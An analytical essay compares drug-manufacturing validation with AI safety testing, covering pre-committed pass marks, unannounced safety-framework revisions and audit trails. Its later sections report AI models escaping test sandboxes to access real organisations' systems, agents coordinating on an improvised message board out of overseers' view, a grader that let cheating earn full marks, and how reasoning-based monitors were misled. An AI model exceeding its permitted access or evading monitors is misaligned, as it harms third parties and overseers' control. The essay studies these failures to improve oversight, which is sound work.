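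The defence is weakest on patient safety. Nobody knows how many people Able's or Ranbaxy's drugs harmed, and Eban expects that nobody ever will. The FDA searched for safety reports on drugs that Semler had tested and found nothing alarming, but a generic that works slightly less well than it should would seldom produce a report that anyone could trace to Semler's laboratory in Bangalore. These cases are therefore good evidence about which records can expose a false result, but they don't help much in estimating how many injuries the records prevent.

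## Setting the test and the pass mark before the result is known

A laboratory can get a pass without falsifying anything if it chooses the pass mark after seeing the results. In the assay validation described earlier, one of the nine recoveries was 91%, although the protocol required every recovery to be between 98% and 102%. If nobody had written that range down beforehand, the analysts could have chosen 90% to 110%, which is reasonable for some other kinds of test, and all nine results would have passed. Every number in the file would have been true, and an inspector who compared the report with the instrument's log would have found nothing missing.

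### What a protocol fixes

A protocol settles five things in advance. The table shows them for the tablet assay and for an invented test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| | Tablet assay | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the method find the right amount of drug? | Could the model give a novice serious help? |
| Method | Add known amounts of drug to blank powder and measure them | A set of virology tasks, with the prompts, tools and number of attempts |
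| Sample | Nine preparations at three strengths | The version of the model and the number of tasks |
| Acceptance criterion | Every recovery between 98% and 102% | Fewer than 60% of tasks solved |
| Consequence of failure | The plant may not use the method to release batches | The developer may not release the model without stronger safeguards |

An AI developer usually hopes for a low score on such a test, and its staff could weaken the test through choices that look routine. Suppose the model solves 55% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and 70% with ten attempts when any success counts. If the limit is 60%, the model passes with one attempt and fails with ten, so a developer who sets the number of attempts after seeing both scores can choose whether the model passes.

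The departments that approve a protocol before the test must also approve any departure from it in advance, according to *Process Validation* (2011), FDA's guidance on proving that a manufacturing process works. Staff should not exclude a result without a documented scientific reason, and their report has to cover every part of the protocol and any data the protocol did not call for.

A protocol constrains a test only if the quality unit approves it before the test is run, so the approval date matters more than the protocol's length. Extra detail in a protocol approved after the test may make it more misleading, because the writer can fit each clause to results that are already known. The protocol also needs a specific pass mark, because a requirement for "satisfactory" results lets reviewers decide what counts as a pass after they have seen the results.

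### Three good batches

A company can commit in advance to a test that proves very little, such as the convention of treating a process as proven after three good batches. No regulation required three batches, and FDA says in its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* that it has never set a minimum number. It also admits that the wording of its past guidance helped spread the idea.

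If one batch in five from a process is bad, the process still has a 51% chance (0.8 cubed) of producing three good batches in a row and passing a three-batch test. With 95% confidence, three good batches rule out only failure rates above about 63%. To rule out failure rates above 5% at the same confidence level, a manufacturer would need 59 good batches in a row, which hardly any could afford to make before selling the first one.

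These calculations are too pessimistic because they treat each batch only as a pass or fail. A batch whose tablets all contain close to 100% of the labelled dose is more reassuring than one that barely passes, and chemists who understand why a process works have reasons to trust it beyond the number of batches that passed. But the convention did not require that understanding, so a company could have a protocol, a criterion and a properly dated signature and still know little about what would make the fourth batch fail.

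The 2011 guidance replaced this single demonstration with three stages. In the first, the manufacturer designs the process and works out what makes the product vary. In the second, it makes batches at commercial scale under an approved protocol, with more sampling than usual, and must justify the number of samples it chooses. Its ordinary staff must make these batches under ordinary conditions, which prevents it from proving the process with a hand-picked crew. The third stage, continued process verification, lasts as long as the product is on sale. The FDA recommends keeping the heavier sampling until there are enough data to estimate how much the process varies, and then watching for trends.

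A company can also reduce continued verification to a formality by plotting charts that nobody acts on. Continued verification is still a better test than three batches, because a process that passed the second stage by luck is less likely to keep passing over many more batches.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The best evidence that advance commitment changes results comes from clinical trials. A large heart trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Investigators who can choose their primary outcome after seeing the results can build the paper around that one. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov was meant to prevent this by having investigators name the primary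 outcome in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered beforehand, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all had been registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit.

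Another of their findings is better evidence about the mechanism. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome that the investigators had not named as primary. If those investigators had been free to make it the primary outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. This comparison stays within the later trials, so it doesn't depend on what else changed around 2000. It shows that investigators could have gained successes by choosing the primary outcome after seeing the results, but not how often the earlier investigators had done so.

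Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations for the fall in positive results. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later trials did not face a tougher comparison. Journals' preference for positive results can't explain the fall either. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new drugs less room to help. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while it had left most of the earlier ones to the investigators. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions.

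In their list of trials, about half of the early ones had a physical measurement such as blood pressure, weight or artery width as the primary outcome, compared with only four of the later ones. A drug can change such measurements more easily than it can prevent deaths. But this doesn't explain most of the fall. Without those trials, roughly 7 of 15 early trials still found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

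The timing of registration is a bigger problem. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so their investigators must have registered them partway through. The study therefore mostly compares trials registered before publication with unregistered trials, which is a weaker contrast than readers might infer from the headline figures. Late registration may not matter much in a blinded trial, where the investigators do not know which patients received the drug until the end.

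Comparing trials on the same medical question avoids some of these difficulties. In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) sorted 322 trials from 67 published meta-analyses by registration date. Trials registered late or never tended to show larger benefits than trials registered by the time they started. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without treatment, was about 19% lower in the late and unregistered group. The margin of error ran from 35% lower to 2% higher, so chance could just about explain the difference.

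Large trials also often fail to show a benefit for other reasons. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33, or about 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Advance commitment probably reduces false successes, but by much less than a fall from 57% to 8% implies.

Many investigators registered their trials late. Leading medical journals required trials starting from July 2005 to be registered before the first patient enrolled. Of the 225 registered trials that Dechartres and colleagues found, some of them older than that rule, only 74 were registered by about the start date, and 54 were registered after the investigators had finished collecting the main results. In *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, which covers digestive and liver trials published from 2017 to 2021, 63 of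 312 registrations were late. Anyone who checks only that a trial has a registry entry would count the late registrations as compliant.

### Safety frameworks as standing protocols

An AI developer's safety framework partly serves as a protocol, because it states in advance what the developer will do about a dangerous result. For example, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new capability level and adequate protections were not ready.

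An AI developer's safety framework applies to one model after another, and the developer can rewrite it between models, so the pass mark for next year's model may differ from the one published this year. A validation protocol, by contrast, covers a single test and ends with a report.

Many frameworks also leave the pass mark vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The low scores partly reflect how young the field is, and the comparison with nuclear power is demanding. But many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition, which makes a test very hard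 to fail.

Stelling and colleagues also noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions. They argued that without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

### Measuring unannounced changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures the problem that complaint describes. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and anything the developers had published about their revisions. Seven had issued more than one version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive versions from those seven and traced 710 commitments across them, counting as a commitment any statement that the developer will do, intends to do or may do something.

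A change to a commitment counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose or what followed from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some accounts made that clear. Others named the general topic but not what had happened to it, which Zhu called a partial announcement, and some did not mention it at all. This gives two versions of the "silent revision rate":

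strict rate = (partly announced + unannounced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = unannounced ÷ all material changes

Eight of the 12 revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were unannounced and 134 only partly announced. The share unannounced was therefore 64% if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30% if they are not (the lenient rate). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

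Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version changed the baseline to "historical rates" and removed the number, and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access, leaving only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Meta also weakened its framework substantially, changing its response to a high-risk result from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but it stated the change in those words in its changelog, so readers could see it and object.

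Zhu also found that 75% of the traced changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48%. It also counts a change as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one way but tightened it in another. The frameworks were therefore growing while many of their existing commitments became looser.

Weakenings were also harder to spot than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were hard to spot, against 52% of strengthenings. Zhu connects this to Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling, since an organisation that cares about appearances would advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. But the gap nearly disappears on the lenient measure, at 33% against 30%. Developers left out weakenings about as often as strengthenings but described the weakenings more vaguely, which explains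 the gap on the strict measure.

The coding is least reliable on whether developers announced their changes. A Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases, with no second human coder. Zhu's later re-examination cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly by reclassifying unannounced changes as partly announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but their agreement on whether the developer had announced it clearly, partly or not at all was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. All the coding models came from Anthropic, whose own policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes.

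The strict rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. It is unclear whether these rates are unusually high, because nobody has measured other industries' standards this way. The safest conclusion is that developers failed to mention a substantial minority of changes and described many others too vaguely for a reader to find.

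### One revision, worked through

Anthropic updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from version 3.0 to version 3.1 on April 2. It published a redline (a copy of the policy with every edit marked), an entry in its version history, and a changelog inside the document.

Zhu traced 61 commitments through this revision. Fifty-six stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new, which makes five material changes. The redline marked all five, so both rates are 0 out of 5.

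Without the redline, a reader would have had only the two written summaries, which clearly identified three of the five changes. They mentioned the topic of a fourth, how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, but not the direction of the change. Neither mentioned the fifth, which concerned when an internal model falls within the scope of a risk report. The strict rate would then be (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

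Five changes are too few to say much about redlines in general, and a redline scores zero almost by definition because it shows every edit. It can also make the important edits hard to find. This redline contained 15 separate edits, six of them editorial, and it included no explanation of which way the two poorly described changes had moved the policy. Readers have to work that out by comparing the old and new wording, both of which the redline shows.

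Anthropic lists a redline beside each version from 3.1 to 3.4 but did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about that revision and openly defended dropping the commitment, yet 58 of the 86 material changes counted as unannounced on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

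### Justifying a change and listing it

California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification. The EU code calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can satisfy both with a few general sentences, and proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment.

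In a June 2026 changelog entry in another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic explained that it had revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The reason may be a good one, but a reader can't tell from it whether the new threshold is easier or harder to reach. In a list entry, the company could still defend the change, but it would also have to give the old wording, the new wording and the direction of the change.

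Zhu's evidence that lists work is suggestive at best. Developers that published more separate items tended to have lower strict rates of silence, but only eight revisions could be compared, and the relationship almost vanished after adjusting for the number of changes. The strict rate did not fall after California's law took effect in January 2026. It was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. This is too little data to show that the justification duty failed, but it gives no sign that the duty helped.

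A duty to list material changes would also let the developer decide which changes are material, and a company could hide a change that weakens the standard by calling it editorial. Requiring a redline as well would fix most of this, since anyone could check the list against the marked text. A word processor can produce a redline in seconds.

Drug makers must do more than either duty requires. When a plant changes a validated process, the FDA expects a description of the change, a rationale, a plan for carrying it out and the quality unit's approval before the change takes effect. California's developers must publish a change within 30 days of making it, and nobody independent of the company has to approve it.

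### Revision or retreat

Developers have a good case for changing their thresholds. No one knows what test score makes a model dangerous, so the first thresholds were guesses, and a company that refused to revise them would be stuck with those guesses. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it, and argued that unilateral commitments should be achievable in the current environment. A smaller promise that a company keeps may offer more protection than a larger one it is bound to break when competitors ignore it.

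A company can still meet a threshold after revising it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that this model had probably not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a drug maker's protocol would have specified in advance whether a forecast counts as a result.

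Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is a harder case. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic found in its August risk report that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, though they may well have met the old one. The old wording was arguably too loose to be useful, since a good textbook can also significantly help someone. But a company trying to avoid the consequences of a bad result would have made the same change.

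To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the changes to both of these thresholds in a section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on how the policy had changed since the previous report. An outsider would also need to know when Anthropic first drafted the new weapons wording, and which test results it had by then, to judge whether it was revising the threshold or retreating from it. Similarly, when clinical investigators change a primary outcome during a trial, the change is much less suspicious if they made it before anyone knew which patients had received the drug.

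Some of Anthropic's records already come close to what is needed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the company's former goals in their original wording, with the date each was set, its target date and its outcome. For example, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards, with a target date of January 2027, and the page records that the company completed it in October. Anthropic's compliance framework is a worse example. Its changelog describes four versions, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check those descriptions against the texts.

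A developer that changes a threshold could also score its current models against both the old and new versions and publish the results. If every model gets the same result under both, the change has had no immediate effect on what the developer must do, and the developer's stated reasons for it are easier to believe. If a model fails the old threshold and passes the new one, the developer would have to explain why the model no longer needs the safeguards that the old result would have required.

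## Keeping the original record and reading it

In the tablet example, an approved protocol stops the analyst from moving the pass mark after one recovery comes out at 91%, but the analyst can still change the result. Laboratory software calculates a recovery by drawing a baseline under the detector's peak and measuring the area above it. An analyst can redraw the baseline by hand, and lowering it slightly increases the measured area. Redrawing is sometimes justified, because the software draws some baselines badly. To tell a correction from a falsification, a reviewer needs to see the first result, the changed result and who changed it.

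### What an audit trail records

An audit trail keeps that history, in lines that the software adds and ordinary users cannot edit. For the failed recovery, it might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Time | User | Action | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Analyst 12 | Started injection 7 | None | File created |
| 14:31 | Software | Calculated recovery | None | 91.0% |
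| 16:42 | Analyst 12 | Redrew baseline by hand | 91.0% | 98.3% |
| 16:44 | Analyst 12 | Printed report | | |

The printed report contains only the 98.3%, so a supervisor who reads nothing else sees an ordinary pass.

*Controls for closed systems*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), contains the current text of Part 11, the US rule on electronic records. The rule requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that independently records the date and time of each entry. Changes to a record may not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record it describes and let the FDA read and copy it. The company must also limit access to authorised people, check that each user has the authority to alter a record, and hold staff accountable for whatever they sign electronically. Under a separate clause, no two people may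 share an electronic signature. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) already had the same wording on audit trails.

The duty to read the audit trail comes from the general manufacturing rules, not Part 11. Those rules require a second person to review the original laboratory records. In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the FDA treated the audit trail as part of those records and compared reviewing it to looking at the crossings-out on a paper form. The European rules on computerised systems are more explicit, requiring regular review of the trail and a documented reason for each change or deletion.

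### How laboratories defeat it

If five analysts share one password, the trail's user column shows only that one of them redrew the baseline. If an analyst can reset the computer's clock, the recorded times are unreliable. An analyst with administrator rights may be able to switch the trail off, make the change and switch it back on. The FDA's guidance therefore recommends giving those rights to someone not responsible for the results.

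The FDA's 2016 letter to Semler, the contract firm in Bangalore, describes the cruder kind of failure. The audit trail was off on three instruments, so the inspectors had to make their case from a spreadsheet and from blood curves that matched too well.

Able Laboratories had a working audit trail, but its quality unit did not open it before releasing batches. Having the trail was still better than having none, because inspectors could use it to reconstruct the fraud in 2005, but by then patients had already taken the tablets.

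One ordinary reason plants leave audit trails unread is their length. A busy laboratory's software can add thousands of lines a day, nearly all of them routine. Laboratories therefore concentrate on the entries that affect reported results, often using a filter that hides everything else. Whoever designs the filter decides what the reviewer will see, and a manipulation the designer didn't anticipate stays hidden.

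### Checking the set-up before the test

A log can be perfect even if the test ran on the wrong equipment. Drug makers deal with this through installation qualification, a documented check that equipment is set up according to the approved design and the manufacturer's instructions.

For the instrument in the tablet example, a technician compares the serial numbers of the pump and detector with the purchase record, notes the software version, and checks that the clock is right, the audit trail is on, and each analyst has a separate account. The technician records what is there beside what the design calls for, and signs. Operational qualification follows, in which the technician runs the equipment to see whether it works, for example by measuring whether a pump set to 1 millilitre a minute delivers that amount. After a repair or a software update, the plant decides which checks to repeat.

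Checks like these would probably have caught two failures at Anthropic on the first day. Both failures came to light in 2026 and involved settings that differed from what the staff believed them to be. The checks are dull, and a software company might understandably regard them as bureaucracy.

### Eleven months without a filter or a log

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, programs that read a conversation and stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. But The Next Web reports that until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges during the gap.

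The cause was a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged traffic reached review. An empty log looks the same whether nobody has asked for anything dangerous or the logging is off, so anyone at Anthropic who glanced at the contractor platforms' alerts during those months would have had no reason to worry.

The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the flag. An outside tip in April 2026 exposed a different failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic also had to correct its February risk report, which did not cover the contractor platforms.

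The raw transcripts of the conversations had survived, so Anthropic could review them later. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human message and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine per million exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

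That is decent evidence that contractors did not use the gap on any large scale, and Anthropic concluded that it very likely had not raised the real-world risk. But the review has limits that a more careful reading of the 62 would not remove. Nobody knows how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. It read the contractors' messages, so it could have missed a dangerous answer to a bland question. The sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts is also small. If about 34 of the 378 transcripts had contained a problem, a sample that size would still have missed them all about 5% of the time. Transcripts also can't show what a contractor did with an answer afterwards, or whether a vendor had unknowingly hired someone with bad intentions. Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

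Anthropic could use the red-teaming exercises to estimate how much Sonnet 5 missed. The company knows when its testers were trying to get dangerous answers, so it could count how many of those attempts Sonnet 5 flagged. The estimate would probably be too favourable, since testers tend to ask more bluntly than someone with something to hide, but it would be better than none.

A simple daily check would have made most of this unnecessary. A script could send a harmless test message on every platform that the classifier is instructed to block, confirm that it was blocked and logged, and treat a missing log entry as a fault. Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that it had other, similar problems it did not know about. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the same document on one such problem, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data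 had been misconfigured "for several model generations without anyone noticing".

### Transcripts that nobody had opened

The second failure concerned Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a closed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its old transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs (single attempts by a model at a test) in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the day after the search began, it had found six runs, making up three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

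The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months, and staff found it within a day or so of looking. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not kept the transcripts, the incidents might never have been discovered.

In each case the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. In a drug plant's terms, the record described an installation that did not exist. An installation check would have meant trying to open a connection from inside the test machine, confirming that the attempt failed, and recording the time and the name of the person who tried. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*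 (2026) explains that the company now tells outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation begins. Anthropic also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't complete a task legitimately is more likely to look for a way around it.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, while gathering files for an outside investigation by METR, in a set of transcripts that the search had not covered. The runs recorded in those transcripts also turned out to have had internet access. The company had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search the large volume of transcripts.

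Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Filtering for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, left 9.2 million, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty, so the search could be missing around half. The four cases may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, since the people who designed the search had already studied them. The wider reading has continued to turn up lesser problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases from October that the company considers much less severe, some of them involving US government websites.

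*Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains most plainly why nobody had looked earlier. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but afterwards it generally did only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. It isn't clear who was supposed to check the network traffic. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic in August whether it had collected network logs from the test environments and who had to review them. He wrote in September that the company's reply had not addressed the question. Drug makers that send samples to an outside laboratory normally sign an agreement that assigns each check to one side, so that neither can assume the other is doing it.

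Whether a company reads its logs also affects its legal duties because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it. A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the record of the January incident was in Anthropic's files for about seven months before the company knew there was anything to consider reporting. If the law sets a reporting deadline but doesn't require companies to read their logs, the deadline is easiest to meet for a company that doesn't read them.

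### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's failure was different because people there saw the evidence. In late May 2026, an internal team noticed that an agent (a model working through a task on its own) was exchanging information with other agents on an improvised message board, and that some agents had reached the internet when they should not have. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

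A security incident was opened on July 5, after the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling it did not know the message board existed or understand what the messages between agents meant. They fixed the faults they could see, and the tests resumed. The models reached Hugging Face's systems within the week. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

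A drug plant tries to prevent this by giving each deviation report a number and an owner, and the quality unit must decide what to do before anyone can close it. When a second problem arises, the investigator searches for earlier deviations on the same equipment. If the May observation had been an open report of this kind, the people handling the July incident would probably have found it. They might still have misjudged it, as the on-call staff did in June, but they would have had two warnings to compare instead of one.

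The July repair also destroyed evidence, because OpenAI wiped the message board as a side effect of rebuilding the affected service. Other records must have survived, because OpenAI later dated the first message to May 12. A laboratory that finds a contaminated instrument is supposed to copy its files before cleaning it, and it makes sense to copy a server's files before rebuilding it too.

### How many runs to read

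Anthropic's figures make it possible to work out how well random sampling would have done. If a reviewer picks *n* runs at random from a total of *N*, of which *k* are bad, then the chance of picking at least one bad run is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With six bad runs among 141,006, the results are as follows.

| Runs read | Chance of catching at least one of the six | Chance of catching one particular run |
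|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7% |
| 55,000 | 95% | 39% |

The right-hand column matters because two of the three incidents each consisted of a single run. Even a reviewer who read 55,000 transcripts would have had a more than even chance of missing each one.

These figures also hold only if a reviewer recognises a bad run as soon as they open it. The runs in the four incidents each took the model about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even at an optimistic one hour per transcript, one person would need about five years of full-time work to read 10,000 transcripts properly.

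Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare, serious events, but it works well for common faults. If 1% of runs have some defect, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This suggests looking for the condition that makes harm possible instead of the harm itself. Only six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, but many more may have had the open internet connection. If 1% of them had it, checking the network records of 300 runs would probably have exposed it before anything went wrong. The true share is not public. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, tests and dates the 141,006 runs covered.

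A reviewer can also start with the riskiest runs. If someone had narrowed the 141,006 runs to a tenth of that number without losing any of the six, a random sample of 1,000 would have had a 36% chance of including at least one, the same as a sample of 10,000 from the full set. OpenAI already had the data for this kind of sorting. Its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to OpenAI, those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents that drove the incident had also used unusually large amounts of reasoning. Reviewers who read the longest runs on unsolved tasks first would have started with runs similar to those behind the incident.

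The right risk factors are much easier to name afterwards. If the rule for narrowing the runs is wrong, the reviewer can't find the cases it excludes, however many of the remaining transcripts they read. This happened to Anthropic in July, when the set it chose to search didn't include the January incident. The obvious remedy is to choose most of the transcripts for review by risk and take a smaller random sample from the rest, to test whether the risk rule is leaving things out. The random sample won't find a one-in-a-hundred-thousand event, but it may find a category of test that someone forgot to include.

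### What automated readers miss

Only software can read hundreds of millions of transcripts, and Anthropic's long-term goal, which thezvi quotes, is to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyse them. Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents, and found that those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and this reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

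A human reviewer can make the same mistake by reading the analyst's explanation before looking at the data. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 was much more likely to recognise outputs from the test environment as coming from real systems when researchers showed it the individual outputs without the preceding reasoning. A second monitor that sees only the actions and the network traffic might therefore catch cases in which the reasoning misleads the first. It would have less context and raise more false alarms, so developers would need both monitors.

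Anthropic's staff also accepted the model's account at first, and in July the company wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September the company had concluded that the reasoning was biased, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. For a record-keeper, the model's reasoning is evidence to preserve, but it has about the same status as an analyst's note in the margin, while the network log is closer to raw data.

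Another concern is that a Claude model checking transcripts of Claude may share its blind spots, because both models come from the same company. The contractor review and the search of 481 million transcripts both used a Claude model as the main reader. A model from another developer would be a more independent check, but sending it confidential transcripts creates other problems.

Somebody also has to act on what the software flags. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use too long. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. OpenAI's on-call staff received a genuine alert on June 27. A drug plant would require anyone who dismisses a result to write down a scientific reason, and a second person to agree. Anthropic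 has said it is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Written reasons would also let the company later count how often its reviewers were wrong.

### What an AI test log must hold

For an outsider to reconstruct an AI evaluation, the log needs at least seven things. The 2026 incidents show what goes wrong without them.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version tested, including unreleased ones | The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which may behave differently from the one customers use |
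| Prompt | The complete text, including any description of the environment | Anthropic's prompts denied internet access and set no limits on which systems were in scope |
| Scaffold | The software around the model: its tools, time limits and number of attempts | More attempts or more reasoning can change both the score and the behaviour |
| Safeguards | Whether each one was on or off, as confirmed by a test | A flag disabled the contractor platforms' classifiers without anyone noticing |
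| Network state | What the machine could reach, tested before the run and logged during it | The prompt and the actual connection disagreed |
| Every run | A number for each run at the moment it starts, including failed and abandoned ones | A gap in the numbering reveals a missing run |
| Grader | The version of the program, model or person that scored the answers, with its instructions | Two graders can give the same answer different scores |

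OpenAI's use of ExploitGym shows why the last item belongs on the list. The public version of the benchmark checks that a model found the right answer and that it did so by exploiting the intended weakness. OpenAI's internal version skipped the second check, so a model that cheated could earn full marks. A reader comparing its score with another company's would not know that the two scores measured different things.

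A complete log also allows experiments that a summary does not. To find out why Mythos 5 acted as it did, Anthropic restarted the model from chosen points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real barely changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This finding helped overturn Anthropic's first explanation. Researchers could not have run the experiment without the exact model, the full prompt and every output the model had received.

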